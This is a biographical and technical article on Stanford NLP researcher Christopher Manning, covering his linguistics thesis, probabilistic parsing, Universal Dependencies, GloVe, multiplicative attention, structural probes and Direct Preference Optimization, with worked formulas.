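# Christopher D. Manning: career, research and views on AI risk

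## From grammar theory to statistical language processing (1989–2010)

Christopher D. Manning is an Australian-born linguist and computer scientist at Stanford University, and one of the most cited researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the building of programs that analyse or produce human language. Students of NLP know Manning for two standard textbooks, and programmers know Manning for the free software that Manning's group has released since the early 2000s. In October 2026, the government of South Australia appointed Manning one of three commissioners of its Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence.

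### Education and first posts

Manning comes from Bundaberg, Queensland, where his father designed and maintained machinery for a sugar plantation. He went to high school in Canberra, where, according to Stanford Engineering's *Laying the foundation for today’s generative AI*, he came across the International Phonetic Alphabet, a single set of symbols for the sounds of any language, in an English teacher's linguistics book. He was attracted by the idea that one science might cover all languages. He took a BA (Hons) at the Australian National University in 1989, and Stanford NLP Group's *Bios for Christopher Manning* lists his subjects as mathematics, computer science and linguistics.

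He already suspected that NLP's reliance on hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules was near its end. After briefly teaching English in Japan, he applied to Stanford on the advice of Avery Andrews, a linguist at his old university. Stanford had no NLP programme, so he enrolled in linguistics. His adviser was Joan Bresnan, a founder of Lexical Functional Grammar, a theory that describes a sentence on several levels, including one for how words are grouped and another for relations such as subject and object.

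He learned the computing nearby at Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre, where he was an intern in the summer of 1992 and remained associated afterwards. Researchers there were beginning to work with a corpus, a large collection of text used to study language or train a model. Before the web, computer centres copied newspaper articles, parliamentary proceedings and legal papers onto 10.5-inch tapes and posted them to customers. A corpus of a couple of million words was considered large.

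By the time Manning received his PhD in 1994, he had moved to Pittsburgh, and a friend had to submit the dissertation for him. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1994 to 1996, where he was the first faculty member to teach statistical NLP, and then in the linguistics department of the University of Sydney until 1999. In September 1999 he returned to Stanford as an assistant professor of computer science and linguistics. In a note he wrote for a company in 2000, he described himself as the only faculty member with appointments in both departments.

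### The thesis on ergativity

In the English sentences "she slept" and "he saw her", the sleeper and the seer both take the subject form (*she*, *he*), and the person seen takes another (*her*). Many languages group the three differently. They give the sleeper the same form as the person seen, as if English had "her slept", and keep a special form for the one who does the seeing. Linguists call the special form the ergative case and the shared form the absolutive. Manning (1994), in *Ergativity*, illustrates the pattern with two sentences of West Greenlandic, an Inuit language:

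- *Oli-p neqi neri-vaa*, "Oli eats meat". Oli carries the ergative ending *-p*, and *neqi* (meat) has no ending.
- *Oli sinippoq*, "Oli sleeps". Here Oli has no ending either, just like the meat.

The thesis examines how far this pattern extends beyond word endings to grammatical relations, the roles such as subject and object that many rules of sentence-building refer to. In the late 1970s the linguists Stephen Anderson and R. M. W. Dixon had argued that most of these languages are ergative only in their endings, while their rules for building sentences treat the eater and the sleeper alike, as English does. They allowed for exceptions whose rules follow the endings, and Dyirbal, a language of Queensland, came to be seen as almost the only one.

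Manning's problem with this was that evidence from a single language often conflicts. West Greenlandic speakers can form relative clauses like "the bear that Piita killed" and "the child who is angry", but they cannot directly form "the man who took the gun", because the noun being described must be the absolutive argument of the clause. By this test, the language is deeply ergative. But it works like English in "Juuna trusts his father", where the word for "his own" can refer to Juuna, the one who trusts, and such a word can never refer to the object of the verb. Tagalog, spoken in the Philippines, shows nearly the same split.

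His answer was that "subject" covers two things. One is the grammatical subject, which matters for relative clauses, questions and similar constructions. The other is the subject in argument structure (who does what to whom), which matters for commands, for words like "himself", and for the unspoken helper in "they promised to help". In a plain active English sentence, the same noun is both. In West Greenlandic and Tagalog, the grammatical subject of "Oli eats meat" is the meat, while the argument-structure subject is Oli. Manning calls this the Inverse Grammatical Relations hypothesis in his 1996 book *Ergativity*. If it is right, deeply ergative languages are fairly common and include Inuit, Tagalog and Mayan languages such as Mam.

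Manning's evidence was narrow for his claim that the division of labour between the two subjects is universal. He studied a few languages in detail and took nearly all his examples from other linguists' fieldwork. Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus that showed little sign of having a grammatical subject, has a chapter in the thesis but none in the book. Jeffrey Runner, a syntactician who said he was no expert on ergativity, called *Ergativity* "clearly written and carefully argued" in a review.

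### From rules to counts

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In the hand-written tradition, a person writes a grammar listing the structures that the language permits. A broad grammar can allow hundreds of structures for an ordinary newspaper sentence, nearly all of them absurd, and provides no way to rank them. The statistical approach starts from a treebank, a corpus in which people have already marked the structure of every sentence, and turns counts of those structures into probabilities.

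In *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing* (2003), Klein and Manning found 70,855 plural nouns in the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes about a million words of marked-up *Wall Street Journal* text. All but 234 stood directly inside a noun phrase. The estimated probability of a plural noun standing there is therefore 70,621 / 70,855, or 0.997, and the probability of it standing elsewhere is 0.003. Someone writing a grammar by hand has to either forbid the 234 exceptions, most of which were annotators' mistakes, or treat them the same as the other cases. A grammar with probabilities allows the exceptions at odds of about 300 to 1 against, so a parser will choose one only when the rest of the sentence strongly favours it.

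Counting has its own weakness, which is that most things are rare. In that million words "stocks" goes with "stabilized" once and with "skyrocketed" never, and a bare count would make the second combination impossible. The usual remedy is to blend what the corpus shows about a word with what it shows about similar words. To estimate a word's part of speech, Klein and Manning used

P(tag | word) = [c(tag, word) + κ · P(tag | class)] / [c(word) + κ]

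where *c* is a count, *class* is a group of words that look alike (the same suffix, say, or a capital letter) and κ sets how far to trust the group. Take κ = 10 and a class in which 30% of words are nouns; these figures are invented. A word that never occurred in training gets 0.30. A word that occurred twice, both times as a noun, gets (2 + 3) / (2 + 10), or 0.42. After 200 occurrences, all as a noun, the estimate is 203 / 210, or 0.97, and the group hardly matters any more.

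*Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* (MIT Press, 1999), which Manning wrote with Hinrich Schütze, taught this way of working to a generation of students. Schütze had been in Manning's year at Stanford and, like Manning, had worked at PARC. Before the book appeared, newcomers had Eugene Charniak's short 1993 introduction and scattered conference papers, many by speech engineers. The new book introduced probability theory and basic linguistics together, then covered the main tasks, from predicting the next word to tagging, parsing and translation. Manning calls it the leading textbook on the subject in his own notes, and Stanford Engineering credits his textbooks with having "helped define the field". Both judgments come from Stanford, though few people in the field would dispute them.

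### The 2003 parser

Dan Klein was one of Manning's first doctoral students at Stanford. Their parser combines linguistics with counting by using a probabilistic context-free grammar. Each rule in the grammar rewrites a category as a sequence of smaller ones. For instance, a verb phrase may consist of a verb and a noun phrase. The probability of a rule is the number of times it occurs in the treebank divided by the number of times its category occurs. The probability of a whole tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the parser searches for the tree with the highest probability.

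"Context-free" means that a rule has the same probability wherever its category appears, so plain categories lose information about position. Klein and Manning found that a subject noun phrase is 8.7 times as likely as an object noun phrase to be a lone pronoun. Suppose a treebank has 1,000 subjects, 348 of them lone pronouns, and 1,000 objects, 40 of them lone pronouns (invented counts with the real ratio). With a single "noun phrase" category, the estimated probability of a lone pronoun is 388 / 2,000, or 19.4%, in both positions, which is about half the true figure for subjects and nearly five times the true figure for objects.

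The fix is to add each phrase's parent to its label. A noun phrase directly under a sentence node, the subject position, becomes NP^S, and one directly under a verb phrase, the object position, becomes NP^VP. The program then counts the two separately and gets 34.8% for NP^S and 4.0% for NP^VP. Nothing else about the parser has to change. Mark Johnson proposed the idea in 1998, and Klein and Manning studied how much further it could be extended.

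They first dealt with long rules, many of which occur only once in the treebank. The program breaks such a rule into steps, adding one piece at a time to the main word and keeping track of only the last piece or two, so it can build combinations that don't appear in the treebank. Then they added fifteen distinctions, most of which a linguist would recognise. In "to see if advertising works", the plain grammar parsed "advertising works" as a noun phrase, because the treebank gives "if" the same tag as prepositions like "of". Splitting that tag fixed the error. In "This is panic buying", the plain grammar parsed "panic" as a verb. Separating finite verb phrases from infinitives fixed this error and was among the most valuable changes.

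| Grammar | F1 on the development sentences |
|---|---|
| Rules read straight off the treebank | 72.62% |
| Every phrase labelled with its parent | 76.81% |
| Selected parent labels, long rules broken into steps | 77.77% |
| First four distinctions, including parent labels on word tags | 80.62% |
| First twelve, including verb phrases split by verb form | 85.72% |
| All fifteen | 87.04% |

F1 combines precision (how many of the phrases the parser proposes are right) with recall (how many of the right phrases it finds). Klein and Manning had picked their distinctions by trial and error on 393 development sentences, so a separate test set gives a fairer measure. On test sentences of up to 40 words, precision was 86.9% and recall 85.7%, for an F1 of 86.3% (86.36% in the abstract and 86.32% in the text). The parser got the entire tree right for only 31% of these sentences. On sentences of up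 to 100 words, F1 was 85.7%.

The result surprised people because most researchers thought it essential for a parser to be "lexicalised", as the best ones of the time were. Lexicalised parsers attached actual words to phrases, so that a phrase about stocks had different probabilities from a phrase about shares. Klein and Manning's grammar ignored content words above the level of the single word and still beat the early lexicalised parsers of 1995 and 1996. It did not match later ones such as Michael Collins's of 1999, which had precision and recall of nearly 89%. Klein and Manning argued that the field had overrated words and neglected structure, and that a small grammar is easier to understand and repair, but they did not claim that words are useless. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave the paper its best paper award for 2003.

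### Dependencies, from Stanford to 186 languages

*Generating Typed Dependency Parses from Phrase Structure Parses*, by Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Bill MacCartney and Manning, describes a program that converts trees of nested phrases into dependencies. A dependency is a labelled link between two words, one of which modifies or completes the other, such as a verb and its subject. Phrase trees suit linguists, but dependencies are more useful for extracting facts from text, where people mostly want to know who did what. The labels became known as Stanford Dependencies, and the group built the converter into its parser.

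Here is "She saw him in Helsinki" in the basic form of that scheme and in the later international one:

| Word | Stanford Dependencies | Universal Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| She | subject of *saw* | subject of *saw* |
| saw | root of the sentence | root of the sentence |
| him | direct object of *saw* | object of *saw* |
| in | preposition attached to *saw* | case marker of *Helsinki* |
| Helsinki | object of *in* | oblique modifier of *saw* |

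The last two rows show the main change. Where English uses "in" here, Finnish adds an ending to the noun, *Helsingissä*. The older scheme gives the English and Finnish sentences different structures. In the newer one, Helsinki attaches directly to the verb in both languages, and "in" is a minor addition that English needs.

Universal Dependencies (UD) grew out of the Stanford scheme and two projects on word classes, and Manning is one of its principal developers. *Universal Dependencies* (2021), by de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, puts grammatical relations between words at the centre of the framework and traces it to theories of grammar that compare many languages. This work is closely related to Manning's 1994 thesis, since using the label "subject" across the world's languages requires deciding what it means in West Greenlandic.

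Manning proposed six requirements for such a scheme. It should give a satisfactory analysis of each language and bring out what languages have in common. Annotators should be able to apply it quickly and consistently, and people without linguistic training should be able to understand it. Computers should be able to parse with it accurately, and the results should help with further tasks such as extracting information. "Manning's Law" is the observation that it is easy to improve the scheme on any one of these requirements but hard to improve it on all six at once. The requirements can conflict. In the Helsinki example, attaching the noun to the verb makes languages easier to compare, but the parser must then link *saw* to a word one place further away.

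The first release, in January 2015, covered 10 languages. By November 2025, release 2.17 had 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. Release 2.18 followed on 15 May 2026, and *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026) puts its size at 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words. Coverage is very uneven. Some of the listed treebanks are large national corpora, while one of the two for Alemannic has 100 sentences.

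Language models now write fluent text without a parser, and researchers also use the treebanks to test what these models learn about syntax. Hiroshi Matsuda and Masayuki Asahara tested 24 snapshots of an open language model, taken during its training, on parsing in 33 UD languages to see when the ability to handle syntax appears (*Proceedings of the Ninth Workshop on Universal Dependencies*, edited by Çöltekin and Dobrovoljc, 2026).

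### The Stanford NLP Group, its software and its students

Manning founded the Stanford NLP Group after his return, and it gave its programs away from early on. The 2003 parser was free to download and open source. Stanford CoreNLP later combined the parser with the group's other tools, so that users could enter raw text and get back sentences, parts of speech, names of people and places, and dependencies. Stanza, from 2020, does the same job in Python with neural networks trained on UD treebanks. Stanford Computer Science's *Christopher Manning* describes him as an early proponent of open source software in NLP. Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford colleague, goes further, saying the lab put software online "decades before everybody else". That is generous, since the Natural Language Toolkit, a free teaching library from the University of Pennsylvania, dates from 2001. The Stanford tools offered research-grade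 accuracy in a form that people outside the field could install.

Manning wrote his second textbook, *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008), with Prabhakar Raghavan and Schütze. It covers how to search large collections of documents, including how web search engines index billions of words, rank matches and sort pages by topic. Manning also taught a Stanford course on the subject.

His research in these years moved from the structure of sentences towards their meaning. His group entered every round of a series of public contests in textual entailment, where a program has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a company bought its rival for two billion dollars, the program should infer that the rival has a new owner. A paper on this problem that he wrote with his student Bill MacCartney won the best paper award at the Coling conference in 2008.

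Manning's *Christopher Manning and Ph.D. Students' Dissertations* lists 34 theses up to June 2025, beginning with one from Sydney on two Australian languages, Warlpiri and Arrernte. Sepandar Kamvar (2004) wrote on personalised search. Klein (2005) wrote on learning grammar from text that nobody has marked up, a harder problem than the one solved by the parser he built with Manning. Later, Richard Socher (2014), whom Andrew Ng co-advised, wrote on deep learning, and Danqi Chen (2018) wrote on neural reading comprehension. Manning had seen this shift to neural networks coming by 2011, when he ended a note for a machine learning workshop by saying he was trying to "swap back in memories of Rumelhart and McClelland (1986)", the work that had made neural networks fashionable when he was an undergraduate.

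## Neural networks, teaching and the Stanford AI Lab (2010–2025)

By 2010 neural networks were becoming popular again. A neural network represents its input as lists of numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic, whose settings it learns from examples. It finds useful distinctions by itself, whereas in the older statistical systems people had to decide what the program should count, as Klein and Manning did with their fifteen distinctions. Manning and his students began using neural networks to work out the structure and meaning of sentences. Some people in NLP disapproved, and Percy Liang, a Stanford colleague, told Stanford Engineering of "fierce resistance to the idea in the early 2010s".

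### The case for neural networks

Manning gave his reasons in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015). The most practical was a long-standing problem with counting, which is that most things are rare. When a program counts sequences of words, as traditional language models did, the problem grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and a trillion triples. Manning wrote that this approach now looked "conceptually bankrupt".

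Word vectors get around the problem. A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, often a few hundred, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. If "stocks" and "shares" have similar vectors, whatever a network learns about one largely applies to the other. This is less crude than the 2003-era trick of grouping words by suffix or capital letter, because vectors capture degrees of similarity and cover every word.

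His other reasons came from linguistics. Jane Austen wrote of "the collecting and transcribing all the riddles", where "the" marks "collecting" as a noun but the object, "all the riddles", marks it as a verb. A part-of-speech tagger has to pick one, while a list of numbers can represent the word as something in between, which Manning thought was closer to the truth. He had known of work like this for two decades. In 1994 his classmate Whitney Tabor used a small neural network to model how "kind of" changed from part of a noun phrase ("a kind of cloth") into a softener ("kind of provoked").

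Manning was less sure how far deep learning would go. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, had just compared NLP to a rabbit in the headlights, "waiting to be flattened". Manning advised against panic. Deep learning had cut errors by 25% to 50% in speech and vision, but its gains on harder language problems were smaller, and he thought that "could easily" remain the case. Large language models have since brought larger gains on those problems. He was more accurate about the field as it stood in 2015, when most of the improvement came from word vectors and little from deep networks as such. He wanted more work on composition, or how the meanings of a sentence's parts combine to form the meaning of the whole.

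### A network that follows the parse tree

His group had already built one system of this kind, a recursive network that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013). The network starts with a vector for each word and works up the parse tree. In "not very good", it combines "very" and "good" into a vector for "very good", then combines that with "not". It applies the same learned function at every step and predicts a sentiment for every phrase. The function multiplies the two vectors as well as adding them, so "not" can reverse the sentiment of what follows instead of just adding negativity.

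To train the network, Socher and colleagues collected sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases from the parse trees of 11,855 sentences. Accuracy on whole sentences rose from 80% to 85.4%, and they found that the network handled negation well. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) later gave the paper its ten-year Test of Time award. The design has mostly dropped out of use because later networks learned to combine words without a parse tree.

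### GloVe

The group's most widely used product from these years is a set of word vectors called GloVe, short for "global vectors". The best-known rival was word2vec, from Tomas Mikolov's team at Google. Its skip-gram method moves a small window through a corpus and trains each word's vector to predict the words around it. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) objected that this method processes the same word combinations repeatedly, when a program could count them once and train on the totals.

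The counts go into a large table. X_ij is the number of times that word *j* occurs near word *i*, and X_i is the total for all words near *i*. Dividing the first by the second gives P_ij, the probability that a word near *i* is *j*. Here are the probabilities for "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion words, with ratios that differ slightly from the rounded figures above them:

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
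|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(word near *ice*) | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| P(word near *steam*) | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

The individual probabilities are hard to interpret. "Water" is common near both "ice" and "steam", and "fashion" is rare near both, so neither word helps distinguish ice from steam. The ratios for these two words are near 1, while the ratio for "solid" is far above 1 and the ratio for "gas" is far below. The ratios therefore reflect the difference in meaning, and Pennington and colleagues looked for vectors that would reproduce them.

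They give each word a vector *w* and a second vector *w̃* for its role as a neighbour. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. The aim is for the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam", in a dot product with the neighbour vector for "solid", to equal the logarithm of 8.9, which is about 2.2. For "gas" the target is about −2.5, and for "fashion" it is almost zero. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this works out if every word separately satisfies

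w_i · w̃_k = log P_ik = log X_ik − log X_i

The last term is the same whatever the neighbour is, so a single number for each word can replace it. With a matching number for the neighbour, the equation treats the two roles alike. No set of vectors can fit billions of counts exactly, and training therefore minimises the total squared error:

J = Σ f(X_ij) · (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

- The sum Σ runs over all pairs of words *i* and *j* in the vocabulary.
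- w_i is the vector of word *i*, and w̃_j is the neighbour vector of word *j*.
- b_i and b̃_j are the single numbers just described, called biases.
- X_ij is the count for the pair.
- f(X_ij) is the weight of the pair. It equals (X_ij / 100)^0.75 for counts below 100, and 1 from there on.

A pair that occurs once may be an accident, so it gets a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.18 for ten occurrences and 1 for a hundred. The weight stops rising at 1, so very frequent pairs such as "of the" can't dominate. Pairs that never occur, which make up 75% to 95% of the table, get a weight of zero, and the program can skip them. Pennington and colleagues chose the power of 0.75 because it worked slightly better than 1, but offered no theory for it.

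Training gives words with related meanings nearby vectors. The closest words to "frog" on the Stanford NLP Group's GloVe page are "frogs" and "toad", followed by several scientific names for kinds of frog. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so a program can solve analogies by arithmetic. To answer "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?", it takes the vector for "Greece", subtracts "Athens", adds "Berlin" and looks for the nearest word.

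Trained on 42 billion words of text, GloVe got 75.0% right on a standard test of 19,544 such questions, the best result at the time. With 6 billion words for each method, it had a small advantage over word2vec, scoring 71.7% against 69.1% for skip-gram and 65.7% for CBOW, word2vec's other method. On grammatical questions alone (such as "dance" to "dancing"), CBOW was slightly ahead of GloVe, 67.4% to 67.0%. The weighting seems to matter more. A simpler method that compresses the table of counts without this weighting fell from 60.1% to 49.2% when trained on the larger corpus, while GloVe improved.

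Pennington and colleagues also showed that adding up skip-gram's training steps over the whole corpus gives a formula based on the same table of counts. GloVe and skip-gram are therefore similar, and differ mainly in how they measure error and weight the word pairs.

GloVe's main limitation is that it gives each word a single vector. The vector for "cell" blends the word's prison, phone and biological senses in proportion to how often each occurs. From 2018, models such as ELMo and BERT computed a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. These context-dependent vectors have since replaced fixed ones in all leading systems.

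Fixed vectors still take little computing power and are easy to inspect, and the group has kept them up to date. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new ones in *A New Pair of GloVes*, partly because the 2014 set had no entry for "covid". With the new vectors of 50 numbers, the F1 score of a program that finds names in 2023 news stories from outside the United States rose from 82.1 to 84.6. Scores on the same analogy test barely changed for the largest vectors, and agreement with people's judgments of word similarity got worse.

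### Multiplicative attention

Manning's work on machine translation is his closest to the design of current language models. The neural translation systems of 2014 had two parts. One converted the source sentence into a fixed-size set of numbers, and the other wrote the translation from those numbers. *Machine Translation* (2019), a literature review, recounts that these systems translated long sentences poorly and that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proposed attention to fix this. Attention lets a neural network weight the parts of its input by how much they matter for the next step. The translation system keeps a vector for every source word and weights all of them before writing each new word.

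To do this it needs a score for how relevant each source word is. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio computed it with a small neural network that adds together transformed versions of the two vectors, so people call their form additive. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler formulas, including this one:

score = hᵀ W s

Here *h* is the vector for the current state of the translation, *s* is the vector for a source word, and W is a square table of learned numbers. The T means that *h* is written as a row. The formula multiplies every number in *h* by every number in *s*, multiplies each product by its own entry in W, and adds the results. This lets the system learn which features of the two vectors should go together. If W has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is a plain dot product, which Luong and colleagues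 also tried.

A function called softmax turns scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose three source words score 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system then averages the three source vectors with these weights and uses the average to choose the next word.

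Translations improved a good deal with attention. From English to German, the group's best system without attention scored 14.0 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. The best single system with attention scored 19.0, before the group added a separate technique for unknown words. In one example, the system without attention changed the name "Miranda Kerr" to "Lucas Miranda", while the one with attention copied it correctly.

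However, much of this gain came from changes other than W. A basic form of attention that sets its weights without using the source vectors already reached 16.8. Feeding each attention result into the next step raised the score to 18.1. The last 0.9 points came from switching to the multiplicative score and, at the same time, to "local" attention, which covers only a window of about 21 source words. When attention covered the whole sentence, the plain dot product scored higher than the version with W, 18.6 to 17.3. With the local window, the version with W scored higher, 19.0 to 18.0. Luong and colleagues got poor results from their own additive version, but they had simplified it and couldn't explain the failure, so this was not a fair comparison with the version by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio.

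The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 and on which today's large language models build, uses a closely related score. It multiplies one word's vector by a table Q to get a "query" and another's by a table K to get a "key", then takes their dot product:

(Qh) · (Ks) = hᵀ (QᵀK) s

This is the multiplicative score with QᵀK in place of W. The transformer also divides the score by a constant and computes many such scores in parallel, each with its own smaller tables. More importantly, the words of a text attend to one another, whereas in Luong's system only the translation attends to the source. This let Vaswani and colleagues drop the word-by-word processing that earlier networks relied on.

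Stanford Engineering says Manning's "simple attention function" led directly to ChatGPT. This is fair for the scoring formula, but the idea of attention came from Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, and the step that made very large models practical came from Google.

### Looking for parse trees inside a network

BERT and similar models learned from raw text, without parse trees. Manning had spent twenty years on parsers, so an obvious question was whether these models had learned grammar anyway. There is some reason to expect that they would. "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", and a model that treated the store as the subject would make bad guesses about what comes next.

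Hewitt and Manning (2019) proposed a way to check, called a structural probe. In a parse tree the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the example "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four. If you know all the distances in a sentence, you can redraw the tree by joining the words that are one link apart. John Hewitt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, explains the method in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. The probe looks for a single table of numbers B such that, for every pair of words,

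‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where h_i and h_j are the model's vectors for the two words, d(i, j) is their distance in the tree, and the double bars stand for length. B is a linear map, which means that it can stretch, rotate and flatten the space of vectors but can't bend it. The flattening is useful because the vectors hold much besides grammar. Hewitt and Manning fitted B on sentences that people had parsed, without changing the language model, and then tried it on new sentences.

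Squaring the length has a simple geometric explanation. If each link in the tree is a step of length 1, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras two words four links apart are √4, or 2, apart in a straight line. The squared distance is therefore 4, the number of links between them. Hewitt reports that the squared version worked considerably better in practice.

Hewitt and Manning found such maps for ELMo and BERT, but not for simpler baseline vectors. According to Oliver's Notes, an online explainer, 79.8% of the links were correct for the smaller version of BERT and 82.5% for the larger one, ignoring direction. A second linear map recovers each word's depth in the tree, which gives the direction of the links.

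One can object that B itself learned from parsed sentences. With enough training, a probe might learn to parse, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. The baselines are a partial answer, since the same kind of probe failed on vectors that ignore context. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog", for example, is always number 17. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

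On parts of speech, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags but let the probe memorise many more of the random ones. This supports Hewitt and Manning's choice of a linear map, although the linear probe still memorised a lot. Hewitt and Liang's experiments covered tags and single dependency links, so they are only indirect evidence about whole trees. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, still presents control tasks as a check on probes.

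A successful probe can show that the vectors contain information about the tree that a linear map can extract, but not whether the model uses that information to predict words. Testing that requires changing the vectors and observing what happens to the output.

### Teaching, the AI Lab and HAI

Manning's course CS224N has probably reached more people than any of these papers. It began as a general NLP course, and in 2017 Stanford merged it with a newer one on deep learning that Socher had started. The merged course, Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning, runs from word vectors and dependency parsing through attention to large language models. Stanford posts the lectures online, and according to its computer science department, hundreds of thousands of people have watched them.

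From 2018 to 2025 Manning also directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), which John McCarthy founded in 1963. He took over from Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher. Carlos Guestrin, a researcher who had led machine learning at Apple, succeeded him in February 2025. In *Carlos Guestrin named as new Director of the Stanford AI Lab!*, Duong (2025) thanked Manning for leading the lab through "a period of enormous growth". Some university pages, including his Stanford Computer Science profile, are out of date and still list him as director.

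The lab's director manages a community of research groups more than a research programme. In Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), Guestrin described the job as supporting students, faculty and staff, helping junior professors grow, and getting the lab's ideas out into the world.

At the same time, the lab became a joint laboratory of the Computer Science Department and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), according to Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL)* (2025). HAI dates from 2019 and covers policy, education and the social effects of AI as well as technical research. Manning co-founded it and was an associate director and senior fellow there when he handed over the lab.

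Manning was president of the ACL in 2015. The University of Amsterdam gave him an honorary doctorate in 2023, and in 2024 he received the IEEE John von Neumann Medal for work on representing and analysing language by computer. The National Academy of Engineering and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a member in 2025.

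## Preference tuning, the debate on understanding, and company roles (2021–2026)

A model that predicts the next word well may still answer questions badly. Its training text includes careful explanations alongside buggy code and popular misconceptions, and it learns to continue all of them. In preference tuning, developers steer the trained model towards the answers people want by adjusting it with pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Manning co-authored Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simple way of doing this. Of his work, DPO bears most directly on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

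Three younger researchers led the project. According to the credits in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), Rafael Rafailov derived the method and proved its theoretical properties, Archit Sharma designed and ran many of the experiments, and Eric Mitchell wrote the first working version. Chelsea Finn, Manning and Stefano Ermon supervised, suggested ideas and helped with the writing.

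### The earlier method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers, called the reference model. It writes two answers to each prompt, and people pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that agrees with these choices. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

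P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

With equal scores the probability is 50%. With a gap of 1 it is 73%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%.

In the last stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically one called PPO, adjusts the language model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

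Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the language model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was trained on.

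RLHF works, but developers have to train several networks and generate text throughout the last stage of training, and PPO is hard to tune.

### How DPO does without a reward model

Researchers already knew the exact solution to this problem. The best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula raises the reference model's probabilities for answers with high rewards. Dividing by the normalising term Z(x), which is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible answers to calculate that sum, so the formula was of little practical use.

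Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The reward is now a log-ratio of two language models plus a term that still contains Z. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels. That leaves a formula for people's choices with nothing in it but the two language models, and developers can train on the choices directly. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

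loss = −log σ( β · log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

If the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the other, the model gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the other answer about a twentieth. With β = 0.1, the margin inside σ is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, so σ(0.5) is about 0.62 and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss about 0.97.

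Training also weights each pair's effect on the model by σ(−margin). The weight is 0.38 for the correctly ranked pair above and 0.62 for the reversed one, so training concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

The paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, because the log-ratio works as a reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing rewards this way loses little generality. Under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in this form, meaning one that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

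### The experiments

In the cleanest test, a small model, GPT-2-large, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier replaced human judges, so the true reward was known. At every distance from the reference model, DPO got a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

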